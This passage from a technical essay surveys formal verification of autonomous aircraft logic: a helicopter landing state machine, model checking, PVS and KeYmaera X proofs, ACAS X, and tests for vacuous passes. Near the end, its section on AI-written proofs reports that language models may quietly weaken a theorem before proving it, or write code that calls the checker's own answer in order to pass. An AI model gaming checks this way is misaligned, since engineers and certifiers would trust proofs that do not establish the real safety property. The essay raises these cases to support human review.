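| 4 | D | Below bingo | Valid | Carries on to the hover point |
| 5 | E | Below bingo | Valid | Descends |
| 6 | F | Below bingo | Valid | Lands |

The formula fails at step 4, where the next state is E instead of G, and again at step 5. A checker that searches for the shortest counterexample would first report one in which fuel runs low in state B. This longer counterexample is more worrying because it leaves the helicopter at an unprepared site without enough fuel to get back.

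The paper's text does not describe any fuel check that the list of transitions leaves out. The fuel check in state C, as Costello and Xu describe it, covers only the route in, so a helicopter can pass it with too little fuel to return. In states D and E, the engine monitors the landing zone and the vehicle's "performance parameters" to ensure that SWEEP remains valid. No letter in SWEEP stands for fuel, though "performance parameters" could be read to include it. In the operational procedure table, the engine sets a bingo fuel variable when it completes the corresponding task, and the variables for the two monitored stages concern only SWEEP.

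The published machine passes the table check all the same, because that check ignores whether an outcome is the right one.

The repair takes some care. If the engineer adds "in state E, return to base if fuel is below bingo" and leaves "in state E, land if SWEEP stays valid" as it was, both rows apply to a helicopter with low fuel over a clear landing zone. The old conditions have to become narrower. With the priority from the previous section, under which an escape comes before a return to base, the transitions are:

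| State | Go to A if | Go to G if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Fuel is sufficient and SWEEP is invalid | Fuel is below bingo | C |
| C | Fuel is sufficient and no route exists | Fuel is below bingo | D |
| D | SWEEP is invalid | SWEEP is valid and fuel is below bingo | E |
| E | SWEEP is invalid | SWEEP is valid and fuel is below bingo | F |

Running the check again produces another counterexample. Fuel falls below bingo in state D just as a deer walks into the landing zone, so the helicopter flies its escape route to state A and only then goes home. This is what the priority rule calls for, so the fault is in the formula, which should allow two steps:

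G((low ∧ ¬landed) → (X home ∨ X X home))

The repaired machine satisfies this version. The published one still fails, since it goes from D to E to F.

A pilot may object to the new rule in state E because, a few feet above the ground, landing with low fuel could be safer than climbing away. Searching the model cannot show which is safer.

Some counterexamples never end, such as one for the property that the helicopter eventually lands or returns to base. The property fails on a flight where the engine goes back and forth between A and B forever because no landing zone is suitable and fuel never runs low. Real helicopters burn fuel, so the engineer can assume that the fuel level eventually falls below bingo, and the property holds under that assumption.

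### Two events at once

Since the 1990s, engineers have applied the same procedure to much larger logic. Two studies looked at the mode logic of a flight guidance system, which determines, for example, whether the system holds an altitude or follows a heading.

*Flight Guidance System Validation Using SPIN* (Naydich and Nowakowski, 1998) describes checking a specification from the avionics company Rockwell with about 30 inputs and 60 internal variables. Its developers had already inspected it by hand several times. Translating the specification for SPIN exposed two misnamed variables, and even a partial search found a transition that could never occur and two broken invariants.

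One invariant concerned altitude select, the mode that levels the aircraft off at an altitude chosen in advance. It required the altitude select function to be active exactly when altitude select is the vertical mode. In the counterexample, the pilot presses the altitude hold switch just as the system captures the chosen altitude. A chain of internal changes then leaves altitude select as the vertical mode but the function only armed. Naydich and Nowakowski saw no obvious way to correct this and referred it to the developers.

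Miller and colleagues later checked a model with 41 inputs and 16 small state machines. The specification was about 160 pages long. The model was representative of a real system, though no aircraft flew with it. They translated 281 English requirements into temporal logic by hand. After corrections to the model and the requirements, the model checker NuSMV verified all 281 in less than an hour on an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

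One requirement was that pressing the heading switch selects heading mode. The checker found two exceptions. Another event at the same moment could override the switch, and the switch did nothing if that side of the duplicated system was the inactive backup. Engineers already knew about the backup exception, so writing it down probably helped little. More seriously, the checker found that some combinations of simultaneous events left two modes active, or no mode active when one was required. Simulation had not revealed these errors.

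The repair was to rank the input events and act only on the highest-ranking one in each step. Of the 41 inputs, 21 mattered on the active side, and the ranking had up to 11 levels. Some lower-ranking events, such as the capture of a navigation signal, could not be ignored, so the model tested whether the signal was still present and responded at the next opportunity.

The table checks for events described earlier assume that only one input changes at a time, so they would have missed these conflicts.

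### Checking decision-making programs

Mode logic mostly responds to a pilot's switches. Researchers have also checked programs that take over some of the pilot's decisions.

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) extended the earlier work from three Rules of the Air to 23 properties, some based on interviews about airmanship. The program it checked, the Executive, stores facts about the flight as "beliefs" and chooses actions from a set of plans. The checker ran the program itself instead of a separate model, and followed every branch wherever more than one thing could happen next.

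The property for the rule about meeting another aircraft head-on was that if the Executive believes an intruder is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has entered its emergency avoidance phase. The formula does not mention turning right. Webster and colleagues assume that the route planner will choose a right turn and that the sensors will detect the intruder, so a pass shows only that the Executive's own logic satisfies the property.

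Another property required the Executive to eventually delete every fuel reading it stores. The check failed after 28 states. In the counterexample, the aircraft had finished its flight and parked with an old fuel reading still in memory. The Executive received fuel readings at three points but deleted them at only two. The plans for taxiing out at the start lacked the deletion, while the landing plans, which the researchers had suspected first, deleted their reading correctly. With two readings in memory, the Executive could have used the wrong one and approved a route without enough fuel to complete it.

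The researchers added the deletion and ran the check again. This time the check passed, covering 365 states in almost two hours. The search was slow because each state involved running a lot of code. Flight simulation had missed the error because the simulated aircraft always carried plenty of fuel.

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* describes checks on the air taxi assistant, whose rules are written in the Soar language. The researchers automatically translated the rules for nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV, and ran 24 queries about an unreliable position sensor and 26 about an aborted landing. Together with simulation and an analysis of the system's architecture, the queries revealed nine faults, with five in the assistant's design, two in the translation and two in the requirements. One design fault resembled the gap at exactly bingo fuel. The rules covered throttle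 settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0.

Humphrey and Muñoz started with a fault that developers already knew about. NASA's ICAROUS, a prototype for controlling unmanned aircraft, has a routine that should load the flight plan after take-off. It never started, so the developers had added code to run it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz built a SPIN model of three components and went through four versions:

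1. The model looped for ever after take-off, because nothing changed the mission status to "flight", which would have triggered the routine.
2. With the status corrected, the routine ran but loaded the flight plan repeatedly. This broke a property that it should load the plan exactly once.
3. The routine now loaded the plan once, but when the landing routine took over, the software skipped the steps for shutting the first routine down.
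4. The last version satisfied all eight properties.

Ordinary simulation of the model had already shown a symptom of each fault. The checker helped trace the causes and confirm that each repair worked for every sequence the model allowed.

### When there are too many states

The landing model has so few states that a person could check it on paper. Replacing its SWEEP and route variables with the eight separate assessments raises the number of combinations to 7 × 2 × 2⁸ = 3,584. If fuel can also take 2,000 values instead of two, the number exceeds 3.5 million. Engineers call this growth *state explosion*. The 41 inputs in Miller and colleagues' model would have more than two trillion combinations even if each input had only two values.

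A symbolic model checker such as NuSMV handles states in groups, representing each group with a logical expression. For example, "fuel is below bingo" can stand for half of the 56 landing combinations without listing them. This works well for yes-or-no variables, but a few numeric variables can make checking impractical. Early versions of Miller and colleagues' model included the aircraft's altitude, and the checker could not verify most properties until they removed that variable.

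They removed it by *abstraction*, which means leaving out detail that the property does not need. The mode logic only compared altitude with certain thresholds, so they replaced each comparison with a yes-or-no input, which took a few hours by hand. Naydich and Nowakowski simplified 12 of their 30 inputs in a similar way. Airspeed could range from 0 to 512, but the logic depended only on whether it was below the maximum operating speed, up to 10 above it, or more than 10 above it, so three values were enough.

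Their model was still too large, so they used a SPIN option that stores a short code for each visited state instead of the state itself. If two states share a code, the checker may skip the second. They repeated the search with 32 different coding methods to cover more states.

Another option is *bounded model checking*, which examines every run up to a chosen number of steps but can miss an error that takes longer to develop. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) used it on the code of a drone's collision avoidance system. The checker let each sensor reading take many different values, so the check was not limited to scenarios a tester had thought of. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) is a more recent study of a flight controller.

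The property itself can also make the search too large. Humphrey and Muñoz could verify that the aircraft reached the last two waypoints in the right order, but SPIN could not check longer formulas covering all the waypoints, even with more memory.

### How an abstraction can hide an error or invent one

If a model allows everything the real system can do and some things it cannot, the checker may report false alarms, but a property that holds on every run of the model also holds for the system. If the model leaves out things the system can do, the checker may miss real errors.

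Two small changes to the landing model show both effects. If fuel can change freely at each step, the checker finds a flight in which fuel runs low, the helicopter escapes to state A, and the tank has refilled by the time it gets there, so the helicopter sets off for another landing zone. This flight breaks the two-step rule, but no helicopter could fly it. If the model instead reads fuel once in state A and keeps that value for the rest of the approach, fuel can never run low in states B to E, so the published machine passes despite its missing transitions. An engineer who built the model directly from the operational procedure table could easily make this mistake.

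In the air taxi study, nuXmv produced false alarms because it had no information about how the aircraft behaves. In one counterexample, the throttle was fully open but the altitude stayed at zero. In another, the sensors went wrong but recovered before the assistant had diagnosed the fault. The researchers added a template of realistic inputs taken from a flight simulator. This seems right for the throttle, but a satellite receiver that loses accuracy between tall buildings might well recover within seconds, and the check no longer covers that case if the template rules it out.

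In the same study, the translator treated some real-valued variables as integers. This hid other errors, because properties passed when they should have failed. The researchers noticed the problem because the proofs finished immediately.

Adding detail to a model can make a check less thorough. Webster and colleagues first represented the collision sensor as a single yes-or-no signal, so the checker explored both values. That model could not express the rule about staying 500 feet from other aircraft, so they built another with positions, speeds and headings. They point out that an intruder in such a model might never approach head-on, in which case the checker would not examine how the Executive responds to a head-on approach.

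In the same encounter, the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the detailed model and 820 feet apart in a flight simulator. The model had let the aircraft change heading instantly. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the separation to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator. The 500-foot rule held for every sensor range tested between 16,700 and 20,000 feet, but only for one intruder flying straight towards the aircraft.

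Leaving a whole component out of the model can hide errors too. When Humphrey and Muñoz put their repairs into an experimental version of ICAROUS, it passed 43 of the developers' 44 tests. The failed test involved the module that monitors other aircraft, which their model did not include.

The landing model also leaves out time. A step might last a second or ten minutes, so "home within two steps" does not show that the helicopter has enough fuel to get there. Checking that the bingo figure is large enough takes a separate calculation.

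### Checking the parts separately

When a system is too large to search as a whole, engineers can use *compositional checking*, in which they check components one at a time and combine the results. A model checker verifies each component against its contract of assumptions and guarantees, and a further check establishes that the contracts together imply the system's requirement.

Brat and colleagues used this approach on the guidance and control parts of NASA's airliner simulation, which has about 5,700 Simulink blocks in total. For the requirement to climb at a commanded rate, the argument used these statements:

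- The autopilot cannot be in altitude mode and flight path mode at the same time.
- In flight path mode, the flight path controller is engaged.
- Outside altitude mode, the altitude controller sends no commands.
- When engaged, the flight path controller sends commands that maintain the chosen angle.

It follows that in flight path mode, only the flight path controller sends climb commands, and those commands are correct. The checker never has to search all the details of both controllers together, but the team had to work out the statements by hand.

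The method also fails if a component does not match its contract. In the air taxi study, the contract required the assistant to confirm that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it, but the Soar program did not make this check. Proofs about the pilot and assistant as a team relied on such contracts. The researchers found the mismatch when they compared the contract with the program. They had developed the two in parallel, and some requirements in the contract had no exact equivalent in nuXmv.

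### Choosing a model checker or a theorem prover

Miller and colleagues analyzed the same flight guidance model with NuSMV and the theorem prover PVS. Once they had simplified the model, NuSMV could check almost any property in minutes without help. In PVS, a person had to build each proof, and while some proofs took less than an hour, others took days.

A model checker is therefore the better choice when the logic has a limited number of modes and yes-or-no conditions, especially while the design is still changing. The engineer can recheck every property after each change, and when one fails, the checker produces a sequence of events that a pilot can understand. The landing state machine fits this description well.

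The model checker's advantage shrinks as the model grows. NuSMV took steadily longer as Miller and colleagues expanded their model, while finished PVS proofs usually ran in under 20 seconds and seemed much less sensitive to model size. Some properties also didn't fit the temporal logic they used with NuSMV. For example, they wanted to show that any two states with different active modes give the pilot different indications, which requires comparing two states that might not occur on the same flight. They also expected to need a theorem prover such as PVS to reason about aircraft trajectories, because positions and speeds can take infinitely many values.

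## Proving properties with a theorem prover

A model checker can search the landing task because the model reduces fuel and wind to yes-or-no facts. Other safety properties depend on exact positions, speeds and accelerations, which have infinitely many possible values. A theorem prover handles these by working on the formulas instead of trying values. For example, x² + 1 is positive for every real number x because a square is never negative. Proofs about flight use similar reasoning on longer formulas.

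Linear temporal logic has a related limit. Sogokon and colleagues explain that it applies to a flying aircraft only after somebody has replaced the aircraft's continuous motion with a series of steps. In *From Formal Requirements to Highly Assured Software for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Muñoz, Narkawicz and Dutle (2018) recommend higher-order logic for unmanned aircraft, partly because it can express requirements that involve the physical environment. In this logic, an engineer can make statements about whole functions, such as an aircraft's position over time. However, a person usually has to guide the prover, as with Miller and colleagues' PVS proofs.

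### The landing specification in PVS

Costello and Xu divided a successful landing into three main propositions with ten supporting ones:

| Main proposition | Supporting propositions |
|---|---|
| 1. The landing zone is suitable | Its size is adequate; its slope is adequate; it is clear of obstructions |
| 2. The conditions are suitable | The altitude is within limits; the wind is within limits; the power margin is acceptable; an ingress route exists; an escape route exists |
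| 3. The helicopter can complete the approach and landing | SWEEP can remain valid as far as the hover point; SWEEP can remain valid from there to touchdown |

A main proposition is true if all its supporting propositions are true, and the model accepts a landing if all three main propositions are true. The researchers entered this model in the PVS theorem prover and stated lemmas about it, including that the landing zone is not valid if the elevation or the wind is out of limits.

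If the wind is out of limits, Proposition 2 is false, because it requires all five of its parts to be true. The zone is then invalid, because validity requires all three main propositions to be true. The same argument works for elevation. It uses no facts about wind or helicopters, so it would still work if any other condition replaced "the wind is within limits". The lemma follows almost directly from the definition of a valid zone.

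Costello and Xu also ran the model on 11 hypothetical landing zones. The first satisfies all ten supporting propositions and passes. Each of the others fails one proposition, and the model rejects it. This is a reasonable test for omissions, because a zone that failed only on slope would have passed if the engineer had left slope out of the definition. But the test takes as given whether each proposition is true, so it does not show that the helicopter could recognise a steep slope.

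None of the ten propositions mentions bingo fuel, so the PVS model could not have revealed the missing fuel check during the approach.

Costello and Xu acknowledge that "this model is not sufficient for formally verifying the specification". They use it to illustrate how a formal record of requirements could give officials evidence. A full verification would need more explicit definitions in place of the model's true-or-false variables.

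For wind, a fuller model might distinguish the actual crosswind c from the decision engine's estimate m, both in knots. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than 2 knots. Then an engineer could prove:

if |m − c| ≤ 2 and |m| < 3, then |c| < 5

The engine must reject any zone with an estimated crosswind of 3 knots or more. The actual crosswind can exceed the estimate by at most 2 knots, so in any accepted zone it stays below 3 + 2 = 5 knots. This proof covers infinitely many winds and gives programmers a specific limit to implement. It also relies on the 2-knot bound on the error, an assumption that can be tested.

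The third main proposition would need a fuller model. Whether SWEEP "can remain valid" is a prediction, so the model would have to limit how much the wind, the landing zone and the helicopter's performance can change during the approach.

### A proof about aircraft in motion

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a much harder property of ACAS X, which the FAA was developing as the successor to TCAS. ACAS X advises pilots to change or maintain their vertical speed, but never advises them to turn. It is meant to prevent near collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, the same limits that Weibel and colleagues used.

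The core of ACAS X is a table that scores each possible advisory in each situation. The table divides the situations into more than 29 million regions, too many to include in a proof directly. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the region in which each advisory is safe, proved that it is safe there with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and then compared these safe regions with the table.

Their model is a *hybrid system*, which combines separate decisions with continuous motion. In its simplest version, two aircraft approach head-on and the pilot responds at once. The model repeats these steps:

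1. ACAS X keeps its current advisory or chooses any other that passes the safe-region test.
2. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration that complies with the advisory.
3. The aircraft move according to differential equations for their distance, relative height and vertical speed.

The theorem is that if the aircraft start in the safe region, no near collision occurs, regardless of how many times the steps repeat or how long each lasts. The proof uses the safe-region condition as an invariant. The condition holds initially, and the researchers showed that if it holds at the start of a cycle, it still holds at the end, so it always holds. They also showed that the condition guarantees separation whenever it holds.

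For an advisory to climb, when the aircraft are still far apart, the condition is

h < (c/s)(r − 500) − (c − v)²/(2a) − 100

Here h is the intruder's height above the aircraft that receives the advisory, r is the horizontal distance between them, and s is the closing speed. The aircraft's current climb rate is v, the rate it must reach is c, and its minimum acceleration toward that rate is a. Distances are in feet and times in seconds.

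Suppose the aircraft is flying level, 10,000 feet from an intruder, and they are closing at 500 feet per second. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The calculation is:

- The aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after 9,500/500 = 19 seconds.
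- Climbing at 25 feet per second for all 19 seconds would gain 475 feet.
- Building up to that rate costs about 39 feet, which leaves 436.
- The aircraft must be more than 100 feet above the intruder, so the intruder can be at most about 336 feet higher at the start.

If the intruder were 400 feet higher, a pilot who climbed no faster than the advisory required would be only 36 feet above it after 19 seconds.

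A second theorem allows the pilot some time to react. If the aircraft stays level for five seconds before the climb begins, the limit falls from 336 feet to 211. But the theorem also has to cover whatever else the pilot might do in those seconds. If the model lets the pilot accelerate downwards at half the acceleration of gravity, the climb advisory is safe only if the intruder starts more than about 640 feet below the aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour may be unrealistic. An engineer using this theorem would need good evidence about how pilots behave before they respond to an advisory.

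The researchers also proved that encounters at other angles reduce to the head-on case. If the aircraft would miss each other by 300 feet sideways, for example, the 500-foot radius in the formula becomes √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet.

They still assumed that the intruder never changes speed or direction, which they say weakens the guarantee. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) partly addresses this by modelling the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently.

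According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the earlier ACAS X proof needed hundreds of hours of human interaction. Jeannin and colleagues first tried to prove safety directly from inequalities like the one above. They found it much easier to start from the statement "at every future moment, the intruder is outside the danger zone" and then prove the inequalities equivalent to it. They still needed the inequalities because a computer can check them quickly against a large table.

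### Comparing the theorem with the real table

The researchers checked the table's advice at all 648 billion combinations of values for which it stores scores. This took about eight days on ten machines with 48 processor cores each. They counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the proven condition but another available advisory would have passed.

For the basic condition, they checked only the roughly 196 billion combinations in which ACAS X had not already issued an advisory, and found about 15 billion counterexamples. The designers regarded many of these as false alarms, because ACAS X avoids disturbing pilots and often begins with a mild advisory that it can strengthen later.

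Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about *safeable* advisories, which are either already safe or can still become safe through a later advisory. With this condition, the number of counterexamples among all 648 billion combinations fell to between 32 million and 899 million (at most 0.14%), depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

In one counterexample to the basic condition, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both continue, they pass after 20 seconds with the first aircraft about 560 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft gains only 68 more feet, and the intruder passes about 32 feet above it. ACAS X could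 still prevent this by changing its advice in time. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour independently through simulation and was already correcting it.

In a counterexample to the safeable condition, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart and closing at only 90 feet per second. Both are descending, 300 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is to maintain the current descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The strongest later advisory would increase this only to 2,500, which is too little to avoid the intruder. An initial advisory to climb would have avoided it.

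A counterexample does not always mean danger, because Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety but did not prove that they are necessary. The comparison could also miss dangers, because it checked only the stored points, while ACAS X interpolates between them, and it assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. The researchers therefore call it a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

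For another 11 to 14 billion combinations, none of the available advisories met the safeable condition. The theorem does not cover these, because it applies only while ACAS X has an advisory that meets the condition, and the researchers had not proved that it always would have one.

### NASA's separation proofs

Unmanned aircraft need a precise version of the rule that pilots keep "well clear" of other traffic. Muñoz and his colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center have developed well-clear definitions and an alerting system called DAIDALUS, and they use PVS to prove properties of this kind of logic. They think the resulting software may be easier to certify.

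A useful property to prove is symmetry, which means that two aircraft always agree on whether they are well clear of each other. Let p be the intruder's position relative to the first aircraft and u its relative velocity. From the intruder's point of view, these become −p and −u. Suppose the rule depends only on the distance |p|, the relative speed |u| and the product p·u, which shows whether the aircraft are approaching. None of these changes when p and u both change sign, since (−p)·(−u) = p·u. The two aircraft therefore reach the same answer for every position and velocity. A rule that used each aircraft's own speed would lack this guarantee, and one aircraft might raise an alert while the other did not.

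The proof assumes exact real numbers, but flight software rounds its results, so two computers might disagree when the aircraft are at the boundary, even though the mathematical rule is symmetric. To look for such problems, the NASA group has used model animation, in which engineers run the formal definitions on test cases and compare the results with the software's.

Other researchers have proved properties of the manoeuvres that aircraft use to avoid each other. Brat and colleagues mention a PVS proof of an air traffic algorithm for resolving conflicts and returning to course, and a proof in an earlier version of KeYmaera X about curved avoidance manoeuvres.

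### Refinement

Every proof described so far rests on assumptions about lower-level details, such as a wind estimate or a pilot's reaction. In *refinement*, engineers develop an abstract description into more detailed ones and prove that each level meets the requirements of the level above. An assumption at one level becomes a *proof obligation* at the next, a statement that engineers must prove before the higher-level proof applies to the real design.

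The crosswind theorem assumed an error of at most 2 knots. TALOS, the decision engine on the UH-1, stopped updating its wind estimate at 50 feet. An engineer could meet the obligation by assuming that the estimate at 50 feet is accurate to within 1 knot and the wind changes by no more than 1 knot below that height. If flight tests then showed changes of 3 knots, the total error could reach 4 knots. The engine would then have to either reject any estimated crosswind of 1 knot or more, or keep updating its estimate closer to the ground.

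Engineers can refine behaviour in a similar way. Suppose an abstract specification allows the engine to select any landing zone that passes all eight assessments, and a more detailed design selects the nearest one that passes. The engineer proves that the design starts in a permitted state and can take only steps that the specification allows. It follows that if the specification rules out landing in a bad zone, the design does too.

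This argument works for safety properties but not for liveness properties, because a design that rejects every zone takes only permitted steps but never lands.

Costello and Xu matched each step of their flowchart for programmers to one of the ten supporting propositions. This matching helps a reviewer trace where a step came from, but it does not prove that the flowchart permits only what the specification permits. They also did not refine the flowchart into code.

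Refinement can also save work when a model changes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses ACAS X as an example, replacing the condition about every future moment with the explicit inequalities. Once researchers have proved the replacement correct, they can carry over the original safety proof.

Changes to the prover can still break existing proofs. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), a study of software for self-driving vehicles, reports that earlier KeYmaera X proofs had to be redone from scratch because newer releases had dropped some of the commands. An aircraft can stay in service for decades, so its manufacturer would have to preserve the old tools or maintain the proofs.

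### Proofs written by AI

Language models can now do much of the proof writing. They don't need to be reliable, because the prover checks every step and rejects any proof with a mistake, and the model can then try again.

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write proofs for KeYmaera X. The model analyses the problem and proposes a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails. The model then summarises the findings and tries again.

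The researchers tested this on five problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear plant. The existing automation in KeYmaera X solved none of them. GPT-5 solved two when it received the full record of its previous attempts, and all five when it worked from its own summaries. Each problem was limited to eight runs and $24 of model use. The researchers say the cooling problem had taken a human expert three days.

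The five problems combine decisions with continuous motion or change, as the ACAS X proofs do, although none of them involves an aircraft. A model could therefore quite likely also take over much of the work on proofs about flight.

Work on actual flight software has begun too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow in which AI agents study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems in the Lean 4 prover, with almost no human involvement. Across three codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are the clearest evidence that the work was useful, since the number of theorems doesn't show how many matter for safety.

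Wang and colleagues instead had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT turn requirements for nine aerospace control components into assertions in C code, which a conventional verification tool then checked. The tool checked only the assertions the models wrote, so a mistranslated requirement could still pass.

The same risk arises when AI writes the proof. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) warns that a model may rewrite a problem to make it easier and then prove the new version without showing that the two are equivalent. The prover accepts such a proof because every step is correct.

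Suppose an engineer asks an AI to prove that the helicopter never selects a landing zone with a crosswind of 5 knots or more. The AI could succeed by assuming that the wind estimate is always exact. Or it could define "wind within limits" as a true-or-false variable and prove that the engine checks the variable, which is roughly what the PVS landing model does. Both proofs would be valid, but they wouldn't show what happens when the estimate is wrong.

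People therefore still have to compare the theorem with the original requirement, read every definition it uses, and look for added assumptions. Lean helps by listing the axioms behind a proof, but the list doesn't include assumptions written into the theorem. If the theorem concerns a mathematical copy of the flight code, somebody also has to establish that the copy behaves like the code. A reviewer can do all this without following the proof, but it would still be a lot of reading for 1,200 theorems.

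## Testing whether a passed check means anything

*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* points out that most model checkers give no further information when a property passes. The property may have passed only because the dangerous situation never arose in the model, or because the property is so weak that a bad design would also satisfy it. An engineer can test for both problems, then compare the specification with real landing zones and flights.

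### Vacuous passes

A pass is *vacuous* if some part of the property made no difference to the result. The standard example is "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system where nobody makes a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues' estimate that about 20% of properties pass vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues also found that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. The estimate is old and concerns computer chips, so the rate for flight control could be quite different. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity after a pass.

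The basic test is to replace part of the property with "true" or "false", whichever makes the property harder to satisfy, and run the check again. If the property still passes, that part did not affect the result. This works when the part occurs only once in the formula.

The fuel rule for the landing task shows how the test can miss a problem. The rule requires a helicopter with low fuel to be on its way home within two steps:

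G((low ∧ ¬landed) → (X home ∨ X X home))

The published state machine passes this rule despite its missing fuel checks if the model reads the fuel level only in state A. To test whether the pass is vacuous, the engineer replaces everything after the arrow with "false". The new formula means "fuel is never low before landing". It fails because fuel can be low in state A, where the helicopter correctly goes home. The original pass therefore counts as non-vacuous, and the test does not reveal the missing fuel checks.

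A separate property for each state solves this. For state E, where the helicopter descends from its hover, the property is:

G((low ∧ descending) → (X home ∨ X X home))

The check still passes with "false" after the arrow because fuel is never low during the descent in this model, so the original pass was vacuous. If the model let fuel fall at any step, the same test would fail and produce a run in which fuel is low in state E. Such a run, called a witness, shows that the situation does arise.

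A property can also pass because part of its condition is irrelevant. For example, the property "if SWEEP is invalid in state B, the helicopter is not on the ground at the next step" would hold even without the condition on SWEEP, because no transition leads directly from B to the ground, so the pass is no evidence that the SWEEP check works.

Some properties contain a part that has no effect, whatever system they describe. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a requirement that, at some point in the next 10 time units, the speed must either be above 100 or go above 80 within a further 10 time units. The first option adds nothing, because any speed above 100 is also above 80. A tool that treats the two comparisons as unrelated yes-or-no facts cannot detect this, so the speeds must first be divided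 into non-overlapping ranges.

### Planted errors

Another way to test a check is to put a mistake into the design on purpose and see whether the check still passes. Software engineers call this mutation testing.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies mutation testing to programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write a specification alongside the code and a verifier proves that the code satisfies it. One program was supposed to return every element that two lists share, but its specification required only that each returned element be in both lists. If someone deletes the step that collects the elements, the program always returns an empty list and still passes, because an empty list contains no wrong elements.

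Amaral and colleagues built a tool that makes 40 kinds of small change and ran it on 794 real programs. They examined 284 of the changes that the verifier did not catch and found five weak specifications. Most of the work in this kind of test is sorting through uncaught changes, because many are harmless. For example, if an engineer reverses the order in which the decision engine checks size and slope, the engine still accepts the same zones.

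*DafnyCert* (2026) reduces this work by looking for an input on which the original and changed programs give different outputs. If both programs satisfy the specification, the specification must permit more than one behaviour. That would not always be a fault in the landing specification, which deliberately lets the engine choose any spot within the clearance envelope, so somebody still has to decide whether both behaviours are acceptable.

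Here are three errors that an engineer could plant in the landing specification, with the result from each of three checks:

| Planted error | Completeness and consistency check | Costello and Xu's 11 test zones | Model check that the helicopter never lands when SWEEP is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave slope out of the definition of a valid zone | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Swap the two outcomes in state E, so that the helicopter lands if SWEEP is invalid | Missed | Missed | Caught |
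| Raise the fore-and-aft slope limit from 5 degrees to 50 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The test zones catch the first error because one of them fails only on slope. They miss the second error because they test the definition of a valid zone, not the state machine. All three checks miss the third error because none contains the slope limit. Planting this error would show that the checks provide no evidence about any of the numerical limits.

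Planted errors are also useful when AI writes the specification. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes a test in which one AI agent writes a specification and another writes a program to meet it. The researchers don't consider a successful proof sufficient, so they also change conditions in the specification to see whether the check detects the changes, and look for programs that call the first agent's definition of a correct answer. Such a program passes without showing that the second agent understood the task.

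### Known good and bad cases

An engineer can also test the specification on cases where the right answer is already known. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a version of this for Dafny. A language model proposes wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept, such as values just past a boundary, and the specification's score is the share it rejects.

For the landing specification, bad cases of this kind would include a slope of 5.1 degrees, a crosswind of exactly 5 knots and a zone at exactly 3,000 feet. The specification should reject all three. But a specification that rejected everything would also pass on bad cases, so the test also needs zones that a good pilot would accept. Ten of Costello and Xu's 11 test zones are bad and the other is ideal, so the set has no zone that is imperfect but usable.

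Costello and Xu's example of a suitable landing zone, an empty football field, is a realistic case that should pass. They write that SWEEP would "easily be valid" on most of it, but in calm wind the specification rejects the field because the wind assessment requires a headwind of at least 2 knots.

"Calm" may be a loose description of a light breeze, or the 2-knot minimum may be a mistake. The paper gives no reason for the minimum. If a programmer implemented it literally, a helicopter on a windless day would reject one zone after another until its fuel fell below bingo, then go home. It would also abandon an approach if a 3-knot breeze dropped to 1 knot. Neither outcome is dangerous in itself, but the helicopter would fail to do its job in conditions the researchers consider easy.

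The size assessment has a problem in the other direction. It requires a circle 1.5 rotor diameters across, which the paper gives as 75 feet, implying a 50-foot rotor. The H-60's main rotor has a published diameter of 53 feet 8 inches, so 1.5 diameters is 80.5 feet. A centred rotor would have 10 feet 8 inches between its blade tips and the edge of the 75-foot circle, instead of 13 feet 5 inches in the larger one.

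A 78-foot clearing is a useful test case because it passes the 75-foot limit but breaks the 1.5-diameter rule. The difference may not matter much in practice, since 75 feet is about 1.4 diameters, but the incorrect limit makes the helicopter accept zones that the rule should exclude.

### Why a true-or-false model misses both errors

The PVS model takes as inputs whether the size is adequate and whether the wind is within limits, so it doesn't represent the rotor, the circle or the wind speed. Someone could change 75 feet to 7.5 feet in the written protocol, and every proof would still hold.

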